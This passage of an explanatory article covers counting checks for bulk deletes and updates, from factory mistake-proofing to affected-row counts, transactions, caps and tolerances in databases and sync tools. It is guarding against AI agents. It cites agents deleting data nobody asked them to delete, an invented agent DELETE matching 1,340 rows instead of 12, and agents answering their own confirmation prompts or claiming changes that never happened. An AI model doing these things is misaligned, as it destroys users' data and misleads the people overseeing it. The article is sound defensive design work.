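# Counting checks on bulk deletes and updates by AI agents

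## Counting as mistake-proofing: from the assembly line to the database

A counting check compares the number of things an operation touches with a number or limit fixed beforehand, and stops the operation or raises a warning when the comparison fails. In software, it mainly protects stored data from bulk changes. If a command should delete a dozen records and is about to delete a thousand, anyone can tell from the count alone that something is wrong, even without knowing which records the command selected. These checks matter more now that AI systems write and run such commands themselves, often without a person reading each one first. The idea comes from factories, where engineers class it as a form of mistake-proofing.

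Mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke* in Japanese, means arranging a process so that a worker's error is either impossible or immediately obvious. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who helped design Toyota's production system, developed it into a method in the 1960s, and his books reached English readers in the 1980s. An earlier term was *baka-yoke*, or fool-proofing. According to Bruce Hamilton, who heads the manufacturing-training organisation GBMP, Shingo told managers at Panasonic that the word insulted their workers, and replaced "fool" with "mistake". The new term reflected his view that people will always make errors, and that an error becomes a defect only if nobody catches it in time. It therefore makes more sense to alter the workbench than to tell the worker to be careful.

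Most of the devices are small and cheap. *Mistake-Proofing* (Chase and Stewart, 2002) puts Toyota's average at about twelve per machine and advises building a separate device for each mistake rather than one to catch everything. The encyclopedia entry *Poka-Yoke* reports that Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, had 3,300 such devices, half of which cost under $100 each. It gives the company's own estimate of its net savings as $8.4 million. Because that figure is self-reported and covers every kind of device, it is weak evidence for counting in particular.

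### Shingo's three methods

A mistake-proofing device needs a way to tell a good state from a bad one. Shingo classified these methods as contact, motion-step or fixed-value.

A contact method tests a physical attribute of the product, such as its shape or size, or whether a part is present. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial*, repeat a case from General Motors. A machine welded nuts to a sheet-metal panel, feeding them in from underneath, where the operator could not see them. If the feed jammed, the machine still ran its cycle but welded nothing, and sometimes nobody noticed until the car body was assembled and a bolt had no nut to go into. The engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that it touched the nut. The machine then ran only when a nut was in place and current flowed.

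A motion-step method checks that the worker has gone through a series of steps. One such device senses each component as it leaves its dispenser and, before work on the next unit begins, alerts the assembler to any component still in its dispenser.

As Shingo defines it, the fixed-value method applies where a worker must repeat an operation a predetermined number of times, and it detects an abnormality by checking for that number of motions. Chase and Stewart rename the category "grouping and counting" and widen it to include things as well as motions. In their version, wherever a job has a natural grouping or a fixed number of items or steps, a missing or extra one will look out of place. Counting checks in software fit this broader definition because they count objects.

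The methods are not sharply separated in practice. *Poka-Yoke* describes a drill that counts the holes it has made and sounds a buzzer if the worker takes the piece away too soon. The book lists it under contact methods, though it closely fits Shingo's definition of a fixed-value device. With any of the methods, a device can either stop the work or only warn the worker. Shingo accepted a warning alone where the damage would be slight or where stopping the work was technically or economically too difficult.

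### Bolts, welds and springs

The simplest fixed-value device is a kit. If a product needs six bolts and they come in boxes of six, a bolt left in the box means the product is unfinished, and the worker never has to count. Chase and Stewart add that a kit also guards against surplus parts, because nobody can use more than it contains. The trade magazine Assembly describes a tray whose cavities match the parts in number and shape, so the operator can spot a missing part before starting and a leftover one at the end.

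A leftover may reflect a change since the count rather than an error. Some hospitals load a cart with the exact doses each patient needs. A dose that remains after the nurse's round can mean that the nurse missed a patient, or that the treatment changed after the pharmacy counted the doses correctly and nobody has recorded the change yet.

Chase and Stewart's example of a counter is stricter. A manufacturer of car bodies wanted to ensure that workers made all ten welds on a part. It connected a counter to the portable spot welder and to the pneumatic clamp holding the part, and the clamp would not open until the welder had fired ten times. The worker cannot forget or skip this check. But as with any count, the total can be correct when the items are wrong. If a worker fires twice on the same spot, the counter records both firings, so the clamp would open after ten firings with one weld missing.

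In one of Shingo's early examples, workers assembling a switch with two push buttons had to put a spring under each button, and they sometimes forgot one. As Grout and Downs describe the remedy, the worker first counted two springs from the bin into a small dish. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the switch was missing one, and the worker could add it immediately.

In *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, a post on his manufacturing blog, Baudin (2014) traced the dish to page 44 of Shingo's book *Zero Quality Control*. He objected that it adds a handling step and neither physically prevents the mistake nor detects it immediately. He thought a new operator, or one standing in for a sick colleague, would probably skip it to keep up the pace. In the discussion under the post, he added that in an emergency people will bypass any device that adds labour.

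The complaint about detection seems too harsh, since the worker sees the leftover spring while the switch is still on the bench and easy to fix. He is surely right about skipping. If a worker takes springs straight from the bin, the dish is empty, just as it is after a correct assembly, so it gives no warning of a missing spring. The spot-weld counter avoids this problem because the machine counts whether or not the worker remembers to.

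### Where the number comes from

In each of these cases, the product's design fixes the number. The switch has two buttons, so it needs two springs. Because the number comes from the design, a worker who puts the wrong number of springs in the dish does not change the number used to check the work.

Douglas Stewart and John Grout, whose recommendations *Poka-Yoke* summarises, say that mistake-proofing requires someone to know the outcome of the process in advance, as a standard for comparison. The process must also be stable and allow a break between cause and effect where the device can go.

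Bulk changes to a database don't consistently meet these conditions. One request may concern twelve records and the next nine thousand, and there is no engineering drawing that gives the right number. Factory experience is therefore evidence only by analogy. It shows that a count works well when the number is known and independent, and getting such a number is much of the difficulty in software.

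Mistake-proofing also works better on slips than on mistakes, a distinction that *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter written for people who work on patient safety, takes from the psychologist Donald Norman. In a slip, a person intends the right thing but does something else, whereas in a mistake, in Norman's narrow sense, the person correctly carries out the wrong plan. Slips are easier to catch because a device can compare an action with the right one only if somebody has already decided what the right one is. According to a footnote in the chapter, the technique might have been called "slip-proofing" if Shingo's translator had read Norman.

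### Agents, tool calls and transactions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and acts on other software along the way, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text for a person to read. The model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names an action and gives its details, such as "run a database command" and the text of the command. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the tool call and returns the result to the model as text. Because the runtime is ordinary software, its developers can make it record, check or refuse any tool call. It can do the counting, as the spot-weld counter does, even if the model omits it.

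These databases keep their data in tables. Each row holds one record, such as a customer's account, and each column holds one kind of detail, such as the email address or creation date. In SQL, the language that most of these databases use, `DELETE` removes rows and `UPDATE` changes them. A `WHERE` clause limits either command to the rows that meet a condition. Without one, the command applies to every row in the table.

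A selector is whatever picks the objects that an operation acts on, such as a `WHERE` clause, a wildcard in a file name, a search filter or a list of identifiers. After a command runs, the database reports the affected count, which is the number of rows the command changed or deleted.

The affected count works as a safeguard because of the transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a single unit. When a `DELETE` runs inside a transaction, the database reports the affected count, but the deletion remains provisional until a commit makes it permanent. A rollback undoes everything the transaction has done.

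*What Is Mistake-Proofing?* calls this kind of arrangement decoupling, in which the designer separates an error-prone act from the point at which the error becomes irreversible. The chapter's everyday example is a deleted e-mail that goes to a trash folder first. A transaction also provides the break between cause and effect that Stewart and Grout call for. In this respect a database is easier to protect than an assembly line, because a rollback restores the rows exactly, while the welds on a car body can't be undone.

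This works only if the transaction stays open until a person or a program has checked the count. Many database tools commit each command automatically as soon as it runs, unless the user opens a transaction first, so the count appears only after the data is lost. A destructive operation is a delete, an overwrite or a bulk update that nobody can undo, or that an administrator can undo only from a backup.

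### Twelve test accounts

Suppose that a company's `accounts` table holds 48,000 accounts, one to a row. On Monday a developer made 12 test accounts, and a user now asks an agent to delete them. The agent sends this command in a tool call:

`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The percent sign stands for any run of characters, including none, so the condition matches all 1,340 rows whose address contains "test". These include Monday's 12 accounts, but also test accounts from other days, which the user did not mention, and real customers whose addresses contain "latest" or "contest". The command also leaves out the creation date. Including it would have excluded most of the extra rows, though a customer who signed up on Monday with a "contest" address would still have matched.

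The case is invented, though agents have deleted real data that nobody asked them to delete. It shows why such a command is easy to miss. The command is valid SQL, and the database will run it without an error. Someone skimming it sees the word "test", as they expect. Afterwards the table still has more than 97 per cent of its rows and looks much as it did. The number is the clearest sign of trouble, since 1,340 is more than a hundred times 12.

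In Norman's terms, the agent has made a slip. It was trying to delete Monday's test accounts, as asked, but wrote a selector that did something else. If it had misread the request and tried to delete every test account in the table, the error would have been in its intention, and any number it worked out from that reading would have been wrong in the same direction.

This case is also fortunate because the user said "the 12 test accounts", so the number comes from outside the agent, much as the number of springs comes from the design of the switch. Many requests contain no number, and an agent that then supplies its own is like a worker who decides how many springs a switch should have.

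Software offers two counting checks on a command like this. An exact count compares the number of rows affected with the expected count, the number the operation should touch (here 12), and allows the commit only if they match. A cap limits how many rows one operation may touch. Some database tools also have a safe-update mode, which doesn't compare counts but blocks any update or delete whose selector is missing or unbounded, such as a `DELETE` with no `WHERE` clause.

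## Comparing the affected count with an expected count before committing

In the exact count check, *m* stands for the affected count, *k* for the expected count and *t* for the tolerance, the largest difference between *m* and *k* that the program will accept. Somebody has to fix *k* and *t* before the statement takes effect. The program opens a transaction, runs the statement, reads *m* and compares it with *k*. It commits if |*m* − *k*| ≤ *t* and otherwise rolls back:

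```
begin transaction
try:
    m = execute(statement)      # the affected count
    if abs(m - k) <= t:
        commit
    else:
        rollback
        report k and m
on any error:
    rollback
```

For the agent's command to delete the test accounts, *k* is 12, and *t* is 0 because the user gave an exact number. The database provisionally deletes the matching rows and reports *m* = 1,340. The difference is 1,328, so the program rolls back the deletion, and the table again holds all 48,000 accounts. If the agent then adds Monday's date to the selector, *m* should be 12, in which case the program commits. But if a customer with a "contest" address also signed up on Monday, *m* is 13, and the program rolls back again because the count is off by one.

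The most accurate count available comes from running the delete before deciding whether to commit it. The database counts the rows as it removes them, so the data cannot change between the count and the delete.

The database locks the affected rows until the transaction ends, so anyone else who wants to change them has to wait. A program can compare the two counts almost instantly, whereas a person or a language model may need seconds or minutes. The program should therefore make the comparison and, if the counts differ, roll back before asking what to do. Microsoft's *Handling Concurrency Conflicts* similarly advises keeping any transaction short and not holding one open while a user decides what to change.

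### Software that expects one row

A lot of business software already makes this comparison whenever it saves a record, with *k* = 1 and *t* = 0. Developers often use an object-relational mapper, a library that presents rows to the program as objects and writes the SQL to load and save them. The mapper finds each row by its primary key, a value unique to that row, so saving one object should affect exactly one row. The table's design determines this expected count, much as the design of Shingo's switch determined the number of springs.

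Entity Framework Core, Microsoft's object-relational mapper, can select rows by version as well as by key. When it loads a record, it also loads a version value that changes every time anyone changes the row. When it saves, its update selects the row with that key and that version, and the database normally reports one affected row. If somebody else has edited the record in the meantime, the version no longer matches, the database reports zero, and the mapper raises a `DbUpdateConcurrencyException`. Deletes work the same way. The count reveals the other person's edit only because the update checks the version, since the key alone would still match the row.

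Hibernate, a mapper for Java, has a dedicated class for this comparison. According to *Class Expectation.RowCount*, it checks the reported row count against an expected value, which is always 1 for an insertion. *Class StaleStateException* describes the error for a stale version, or for an attempt to change or delete a row that doesn't exist. Hibernate uses a separate error when too many rows are affected, and this error includes both the expected and actual counts. *Class TooManyRowsAffectedException* gives duplicate primary keys as the typical cause.

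These errors occur in practice. Atlassian's *"Batch update returned unexpected row count from update" error in Crowd*, a support page for the company's login-management software, reproduces one in which the expected count was 1 and the actual count was 9. The page's suggested causes include a wrong database setting and two versions of an application sharing one identifier. None of them is an error in the statement itself, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the selector is wrong.

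Batching weakens the check because when Hibernate sends many statements together, the database driver may report only that a statement succeeded, without a row count to compare. Batching can also produce false alarms. In a case from Hibernate's issue tracker, one update had already changed a phone record's owner, so a second update, which looked for the old owner, matched no rows. Hibernate ignored the zero count outside batch mode but raised an error in batch mode, even though the data was as intended.

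Microsoft suggests that an automated program can respond to a version conflict by reading the new data and trying again. That is reasonable when the second attempt starts from a fresh version of one known row. But if a bulk delete retried by copying the latest count into *k*, that would defeat the check, because the program would expect 1,340 rows, find 1,340 and commit.

### Writing the check by hand

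For a statement that should touch many rows, a fixed expectation of one is no use, and the developer writes the comparison. In Microsoft's SQL Server it could look like this:

```sql
DECLARE @m INT;
BEGIN TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
SET @m = @@ROWCOUNT;
IF @m = 12
    COMMIT TRANSACTION;
ELSE
    ROLLBACK TRANSACTION;
```

A statement that runs between the delete and the line that reads the count can change the count. According to Microsoft's *@@ROWCOUNT*, the value belongs to the last statement only. Printing a message, beginning a transaction or committing one resets it to 0, and a simple assignment sets it to 1. Suppose a developer adds a progress message between the delete and the line that reads the count. The program then reads 0 instead of 1,340. If it expects exactly 12 rows, it rolls back, which wastes some time but loses no data. If it accepts any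 count up to 100, the 0 passes and the program commits the deletion.

Oracle's database has an equivalent, `SQL%ROWCOUNT`, and Oracle's *SQL (Implicit) Cursor Attribute* likewise advises assigning the value to a variable at once. Oracle's 2002 programming manual includes a bulk check. The example in *Cursor Attributes* deletes every account with the status "BAD DEBT" and raises an exception if the statement removed more than ten. The exception only interrupts the program's normal flow. If other code catches it and carries on, that code has to roll back the deletion, or a later commit will keep it.

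Feuerstein (2001), in *Oracle PL/SQL Best Practices*, worried about the opposite failure, where a statement matches no rows. He told programmers to check the count whenever they update or remove data that "should" be there, because Oracle raises no exception when nothing matches. PostgreSQL also treats a delete of zero rows as a success. No data is lost, but an agent that sees no error may tell the user that it made a change when it didn't.

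### What the affected count leaves out

A table often refers to another through a foreign key, a column that holds the primary key of a row in the other table. For example, an `orders` table might record which account placed each order. The designer can add a cascade, so that deleting an account also deletes its orders. The designer can also add a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a row changes and which may change other rows.

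According to MariaDB's *ROW_COUNT*, the count excludes rows that foreign keys or triggers delete. PostgreSQL also leaves cascaded deletes out of its count. In *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, a mailing-list thread Moller started, a user deleted one issue from a tracking table, and the cascade removed five more rows. PostgreSQL reported "DELETE 1", and Moller asked why it wasn't 6.

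David G. Johnston replied that Moller had explicitly deleted only one row. He argued that if the database had reported 1,000 because a cascade deleted 999 others, he couldn't have told whether he had botched the command itself. Heikki Tuuri, the original developer of MySQL's InnoDB storage engine, took the opposite view in MySQL's *Multi-table DELETE and Foreign Key (bad affected rows)* (2004), where he called the omission of cascaded rows from the count a known design deficiency.

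Johnston is right that an affected count is good for testing the selector, and including cascaded rows would blur that test. But without those rows, the count doesn't measure the full damage. Suppose one of Monday's 12 test accounts belongs to a load-testing tool and owns 30,000 orders that the finance team still needs. The selector is correct and *m* is 12, so the program commits and deletes 30,012 rows. To catch this, the program would have to count the orders that point to the selected accounts and compare that number with a separate expected count.

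The count can be too low even when it is used only to test the selector. A report in MySQL's bug tracker describes a table whose deletes cascade to a second table and back to the first. The user deleted both rows in the first table, but MySQL reported only one deleted. The cascade had apparently removed the second row before the statement reached it.

A preview may also leave out rows changed by a cascade. Percona's *Hidden Cost of Foreign Key Constraints in MySQL* tested `EXPLAIN`, which shows how a database plans to run a statement, on an update that would cascade to other rows. Both the plan and the update's result listed one row, without the cascaded ones.

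Since version 9.6, MySQL has handled cascades in a different part of the server. In its announcement, Oracle says that server statistics, such as the number of deleted rows, now include cascaded changes. It doesn't say the same of the affected count that a program receives, so a developer would be wise to test that count. According to Oracle, version 9.7 adds a setting that makes cascaded changes run triggers too, so a single delete can set off still more writes.

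According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the reported count may also be smaller than the number of matching rows in the table named in the statement if a trigger suppresses deletions. Some designers use such a trigger to mark rows as deleted instead of removing them. A delete on an accounts table then reports 0, even though users can no longer see any of the matching accounts.

The affected count for an update depends on the database system. By default, MySQL counts only the rows that the update changed, and a program must set a flag when it connects to get the number of rows matched instead. O'Reilly's *Obtaining the Number of Rows Affected by a Statement* gives the example of an update that sets `arms` to 0 wherever it is already 0, for which MySQL reports zero affected rows however many matched. PostgreSQL also counts matched rows whose values stayed the same, according to wording proposed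 for its manual on the project's mailing list. A check that requires the affected and expected counts to be equal can therefore pass on one system and fail on the other with the same data.

Other statements have rules of their own. The examples below apply the definitions of MariaDB and MySQL to invented operations:

| Operation | What happens | Affected count |
|---|---|---|
| Close 12 accounts, 9 of them already closed | 3 rows change | 3 by default, 12 with the flag |
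| `REPLACE` 12 existing rows with new versions | 12 rows go and 12 arrive | 24 |
| Call a stored procedure that deletes 1,340 rows, then writes one log entry | 1,341 rows change | 1 |
| `TRUNCATE` a table of 48,000 rows | The table is empty | 0 |

The stored procedure is the most misleading of these because the database reports the count for only its last statement. A check for a small count can therefore pass even when earlier statements changed many rows. MariaDB reports 0 for `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, because it classes the command with changes to the database's structure, such as `DROP`, which removes the table itself. PHP's manual notes that before MySQL 4.1.2, a `DELETE` with no `WHERE` clause also emptied the table and gave an affected count of zero.

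### When the rollback comes too late

A correct count is only useful while the program can still roll back. MySQL and SQL Server commit each command automatically by default (autocommit), so the check needs an explicit transaction opened beforehand. Even then, the count comes too late if the agent puts the `DELETE` and a `COMMIT` in the same tool call. The runtime should therefore open and close the transaction itself, and refuse any tool call that tries to do either.

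MySQL commits any open transaction before it carries out a schema change, which is a change to the structure of a table. Suppose an agent opens a transaction, deletes 1,340 accounts, adds a column to the table and only then checks the count. Adding the column makes the deletion permanent. The check returns 0, because the last statement was a schema change, and triggers a rollback that restores nothing. Reading *m* immediately after the delete avoids this problem.

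That remedy doesn't help with `TRUNCATE` and `DROP`, since MySQL commits these too. PostgreSQL can roll both back, and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) includes this among the differences between engines that determine what can be undone. But something still has to trigger the rollback, and an affected count of 0 doesn't show that 48,000 rows were lost. A program that permits these commands therefore has to count the table's rows beforehand.

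### Freezing the list where nothing can be undone

Deleted files, sent emails and cancelled cloud servers have no rollback. Some services keep a trash folder or old versions, but a program can't rely on either. It has to count the affected items before acting, and the data may change between the count and the action.

Suppose an outside login service holds the company's accounts, and its interface supports searching and deleting but not transactions. This time the agent's selector is right and matches accounts created today whose addresses contain "test". At 15:00:00 the program correctly counts 12 matches, as expected. At 15:00:04 a colleague's script creates 300 more test accounts. At 15:00:05 the program deletes everything that matches the selector, and 312 accounts disappear.

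The count can also stay the same when the accounts change. If the colleague removes three of the original accounts and creates three new ones, the program counts 12 and then deletes 12, including three that nobody had approved. A tighter tolerance would not catch this, because the two counts match.

The remedy is to run the selector only once:

1. Run the selector and save the identifier of every match.
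2. Compare the length of the saved list with *k*, and stop on a mismatch.
3. Act on the saved identifiers one by one, without running the selector again.
4. Compare the number of successes with the length of the list.

In the first case, the program deletes the 12 saved accounts but not the 300 new ones. In the second, it deletes nine, finds that three no longer exist, and doesn't delete their replacements.

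This only works if an identifier keeps pointing to the same thing. An account number normally does, but "the third search result" does not, and a file name may not, because somebody may save new contents under the old name after the program has made its list. Entity Framework Core's method for single rows also works here. The program saves a version along with each identifier and acts only if both still match. For a file, the version could be a hash, a short value computed from the contents. Unless the storage service can check the hash and delete the file in one request, the file could still change between the two steps, though that gap is far shorter than the wait for a person's approval.

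Some identifiers stand for many objects. A message to one mailing-list address may reach 9,000 people, and deleting one folder or cloud project removes everything inside it. These actions resemble cascades in a database, and the program has to expand such identifiers into individual recipients, files or servers before it counts.

Processing a list one item at a time is also not all-or-nothing, as a transaction is. If the program crashes after the seventh of 12 deletions, seven objects are gone and five remain. The program should record each result so that a second run can start from the eighth. This is essential when sending emails, because starting over would send the first seven twice.

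Inside a database, a program can close the gap between the count and the delete with a stricter isolation level, a setting that controls how far one transaction sees the changes that others make. Microsoft explains that at the level called repeatable read, most databases show a transaction the data as it stood when the transaction began. A count and a delete in the same PostgreSQL transaction would then work on the same 12 accounts. SQL Server instead locks the rows that the transaction has read, which doesn't prevent a thirteenth from being added, so the program needs a stricter level called serializable. Either way, the transaction must stay open from the count to the delete. That makes the method unsuitable when a person has to approve the count first, but a frozen list still works in that case.

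### Choosing the tolerance

If the expected number comes from an exact source, the tolerance should be zero. The user said 12 accounts, and Monday's customer with the "contest" address makes 13, so with a tolerance of one, the agent would delete that customer.

A tolerance makes sense when *k* is an older count of data that keeps changing. Suppose a user wants all unconfirmed sign-ups deleted. A report listed 9,000 an hour ago, and about 40 new ones arrive each hour, so the expected count is now 9,040. If sign-ups arrive independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the number of arrivals is the square root of its average, here √40 ≈ 6.3. With *t* set at three standard deviations, or about 19, chance alone would stop the operation only two or three times in a thousand.

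Counting again one minute before the delete works much better. The average number of arrivals in that minute is 0.67, three standard deviations come to about 2.4, and a tolerance of 3 is enough. A fresher count is usually better than a larger tolerance, because each unit of tolerance is a row that the program might wrongly delete unnoticed.

Setting the tolerance as a fixed percentage of the expected count is convenient but lenient on large operations. A tolerance of one per cent allows no error when 12 rows are expected, but allows an error of 90 rows when 9,000 are expected. Whether 90 wrong rows are acceptable depends on what the rows are, which the percentage doesn't reflect. A developer can also set an absolute limit and apply whichever is smaller.

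The tolerance can differ above and below the expected count. For a delete, the danger is normally too many rows. If a colleague has already removed two of the 12 test accounts, *m* is 10 and nobody has lost anything, so the program could accept 9 to 12 rows but never 13. Oracle's bad-debt example has no lower limit, and neither does PostgREST, a web interface for PostgreSQL, when a request states a maximum. For an update, the lower limit matters more. If an agent has to block 12 stolen accounts and the database reports 10 matched rows, two of the accounts may still be open.

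## Capping one batch and the total over time

An expected count has to come from somebody who knows the task. A cap is an upper limit on how many objects one operation may touch. But an administrator can set a cap months in advance, without knowing what anyone will ask for. If agents may delete at most 100 rows at a time from the `accounts` table, the cap would stop the delete that matches 1,340 rows even if the user had never mentioned the number 12.

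A cap checks only the size of an operation, so it lets through every error smaller than the limit. If the selector matches 13 accounts (Monday's 12 and the customer with the "contest" address), the cap allows the delete. It would also allow a delete of 90 real customers and no test accounts. A cap can block correct work too, such as a user's request to remove 9,000 unconfirmed sign-ups.

A database program can enforce a cap with the same rollback check it uses for an exact count, except that it commits if the affected count *m* is at most the cap *C*.

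### A limit in the request

PostgREST, the web interface for PostgreSQL, turns web requests into database commands, so a program can delete rows without writing SQL. PostgREST's *Prefer Header* describes an option called `max-affected`, with which a request carries its own cap. The agent's delete could look like this:

```
DELETE /accounts?email=like.*test*
Prefer: handling=strict, max-affected=100
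```

The first line contains the selector. The second is a header, a line of settings sent with a web request. PostgREST finds that the delete affects 1,340 rows, refuses it and returns an error with the status 400, the code `PGRST124` and the number of rows. In the documentation's example, a request to delete 14 items has a limit of 10, and the error includes the number 14.

The option is fairly new. According to Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, clients could limit a change only to a single row before version 12.2, which allowed limits of any size. Supabase has since added the option to its own programming libraries as `maxAffected`.

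PostgREST's `max-affected` sets a maximum, not an exact value. A client that expects to delete 12 accounts can send `max-affected=12`, and the request fails if it matches 13. But a request that matches 10 rows or none still succeeds, so the client has to check for a shortfall itself after the change has taken effect. An exact value would catch both too many rows and too few, but it would be useless to a developer who wants one setting for every request.

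PostgREST enforces `max-affected` only when the request also includes `handling=strict`. By default it uses lenient handling, which means it ignores any preference it doesn't recognise or can't fulfil. It also ignores `max-affected` in this mode, even though it supports the option. If a developer leaves out `handling=strict`, the request deletes all 1,340 rows and returns a success.

An older server poses a similar danger. If it supports strict handling but not `max-affected`, it should reject the request as containing an invalid preference, so no data is lost. If it supports neither, it will presumably ignore the whole header and carry out the delete. Small deletes succeed whether a server enforces the limit or ignores it, so ordinary use won't reveal that the limit is missing. A runtime could check at startup by trying to delete two rows from a scratch table with a limit of one. If the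 delete succeeds, the runtime should refuse to make any others.

PostgREST can also call functions stored in the database, but it then counts the rows the function returns, which may not be the rows it changed. A function that deletes 1,340 accounts and returns a single summary row would count as one row. The documentation requires such functions to return a set of rows or a table, but a developer still has to make sure that they return every row they delete. The release notes in NewReleases' *github PostgREST/postgrest v13.0.3* also list a fix for a bug where function calls that exceeded `max-affected` under strict handling didn't fail.

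The `limit` parameter, which sets how many rows a request returns, is a poor alternative. According to the PostgREST release notes, `limit` once restricted only the rows that an update or delete returned, not the rows it changed, so a request with a limit of 10 could delete 1,340 accounts and return 10 of them. A later version made the parameter restrict the change itself. But if the selector is wrong and matches 1,340 accounts, a limit of 10 still deletes 10 accounts that nobody checked, and the client may treat the result as a success.

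### Rehearsing the statement

Liquibase is a tool that applies scripted changes to databases. Its *MaxAffectedRowsAllowedDelete* describes a check that runs each delete against the database, counts the affected rows and always rolls the delete back. If the count exceeds the limit, which is 50 rows by default, the check reports the count, the limit and the statement. The real change happens later, in a separate run.

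By default, though, the check doesn't stop anything. Its severity is "INFO", which corresponds to an exit code of 0, the code that normally means a command succeeded. An automated pipeline that checks only the exit code will continue to the real run. A team that wants to enforce a cap has to raise the severity.

The rehearsal is also unreliable for scripts with several steps. Liquibase's *MaxAffectedRowsAllowedInsert*, which covers the matching check for added rows, explains that the rehearsal runs only updates, inserts and deletes. It warns that skipping everything else can cause both missed problems and false alarms. For example, if a script creates a temporary list of inactive customers and then deletes every account on it, the rehearsal skips the first step. The delete then has no list to use, so the check can't produce a meaningful count.

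The count can also go out of date before the real change runs, and it applies only to the database used for the rehearsal. A rehearsal on a test copy with 200 accounts can't show that the same statement would delete 1,340 from the live table.

### Stopping before the first deletion

When an operation exceeds its cap, a tool can refuse all of it or carry out as much as the cap allows. Two widely used synchronisation tools differ on this.

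Microsoft Entra Connect copies user accounts from a company's own directory to Microsoft's cloud. If an account disappears from the company's directory, the tool deletes the cloud copy. By default, it blocks any export with more than 500 deletions. Typical causes of a mass deletion, according to Microsoft, include an administrator removing a whole department from the filter that selects what to copy, or renaming a department so that everyone in it falls outside the filter. The count is especially useful in these cases because nobody has asked for a deletion.

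Entra Connect counts the pending deletions and stops before it deletes anything. It notifies the administrator, who can inspect the list of accounts. If the deletions are correct, the administrator can turn the protection off, run the export and turn the protection back on. Microsoft warns against leaving it off, and advises organisations that often delete more than 500 accounts to raise the limit instead. Microsoft's separate provisioning service requires an administrator to explicitly allow any deletions above the threshold.

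The file-copying program rsync can also make a destination match its source by deleting files that the source no longer contains. Its `--max-delete` option caps the number of deletions, but rsync still deletes files up to the cap before skipping the rest. According to the manual text in Samba's *[SCM] The rsync repository*, it then prints a warning with the number of skipped deletions and exits with code 25.

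Suppose the source disk fails to mount one night and the source folder looks empty. With a cap of 100, rsync deletes 100 good files from the backup. If the job runs every night and nobody reads the warning, it deletes another 100 the next night. Mare (2014), in *don't sync if it would result in more than NUM deletions*, objected that the cap was "not really a safety feature", because a scheduled script would do the damage a bit at a time. He added that even a single run leaves the copy in an unknown state.

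The complaint, already nine years old, came from a user quoted in *Prevent --max-delete from deleting any files?*, who had pointed out that a daily job would silently delete everything within a few days. In 2005 Wayne Davison, rsync's maintainer, responded by adding the exit code and the number of skipped deletions, but he wrote in Samba's *Bug 2408* that he had no plans to make rsync check the number of deletions before it started deleting.

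Korb (2014) offered Mare a workaround in *don't sync if it would result in more than NUM deletions*. The script first does a dry run, in which rsync lists the changes it would make without making them, and starts the real run only if the dry run doesn't end with code 25. This makes rsync behave like Entra Connect, except that files may change in the short gap between the runs. Keeping the cap on the real run as well limits the damage if they do.

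The rsync manual also contains a warning about `--max-delete=0`. Since version 3.0.0, this setting has prevented all deletions, but in older versions it meant "unlimited". An administrator who chose it as the strictest setting would have had no cap on a machine running an older version. As with PostgREST's header, the only safe way to find out what a limit does on a particular installation is to exceed it on data that doesn't matter.

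HDFS, a file system for large clusters of computers, has a milder safeguard. With the `-safely` option, its delete command asks for confirmation before removing a directory that holds more than a set number of files, 100 by default. The check counts the files inside the directory, so a folder with 9,000 files isn't treated as a single object. But somebody has to remember to use the option, and if an agent is typing the commands, it may also answer the confirmation prompt.

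Cloud infrastructure allows a stricter version. Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and other cloud resources, can produce a plan of every change before making any. A separate program can count the deletions in the plan and reject it if it has more than, say, five. The count must include replacements, where Terraform destroys a resource and creates a new one under the same name, because the data on the old one may be lost. Even then, a database counts as one resource, whether it is empty or holds all of a company's orders.

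For such cases, a size limit works better than a count limit. The database system ClickHouse refuses to drop or empty a table larger than `max_table_size_to_drop`, which is 50 gigabytes by default. This protects against commands whose affected count doesn't help, such as a `TRUNCATE` that reports zero rows. But a table of 48,000 accounts is far smaller than 50 gigabytes, so the default wouldn't protect it.

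### Absolute limits, percentages and minimums

Microsoft advises administrators to adapt Entra Connect's threshold to the size of their organisation. The default of 500 deletions allows the tool to delete every employee's account in a company of 300, but an ordinary reorganisation in a company of 200,000 might exceed it.

A percentage limit adapts to the size of the total, but the program must know that total. In *Max delete percentage or GB?*, a user of rclone, which synchronises files with cloud storage, asked for a limit on deletions by total size or as a percentage of the library. Someone replied that a size limit would be reasonably easy, while a percentage would be possible but tricky because rclone normally doesn't know the total until partway through.

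A third kind of limit sets the minimum number of objects that must remain. If a store holds *N* objects and a delete would remove *m* of them, an absolute cap requires *m* ≤ *C*, a percentage cap requires *m*/*N* ≤ *p*, and a minimum requires *N* − *m* ≥ *F*. The table gives the largest delete that each limit would allow in stores of different sizes.

| Objects in the store | Cap of 500 | Cap of 1 per cent | At least 250 must remain |
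|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 3 | 50 |
| 48,000 | 500 | 480 | 47,750 |
| 2,000,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 1,999,750 |

Requiring a minimum number to remain is useful for servers that share the same work, because the harm depends mostly on whether enough of them are left to handle the load. It makes little sense for customer records, because the 250 that remain can't replace the 47,750 that are gone.

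Amazon added a limit of this kind after an outage of its storage service S3 in February 2017. An engineer investigating a billing system problem ran a command to remove a few servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more, including servers that other parts of S3 depended on. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. An engineer can still enter the wrong number, but these limits restrict the damage without anyone having to state how many servers the task should involve.

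A percentage also depends on the choice of total. If an agent deletes all 200 of one customer's orders from a table of two million orders, it has deleted 0.01 per cent of the table but 100 per cent of that customer's orders. In a database shared by many customers, a percentage cap should apply to each customer's data separately.

Repeated operations can also remove far more than a percentage cap allows in one operation. If each may remove 10 per cent of the remaining objects, ten operations leave 35 per cent of the original number, and 22 leave less than 10 per cent. A minimum number of remaining objects avoids this problem because the count already reflects earlier removals. The other limits need a separate record of earlier operations.

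### A budget across calls

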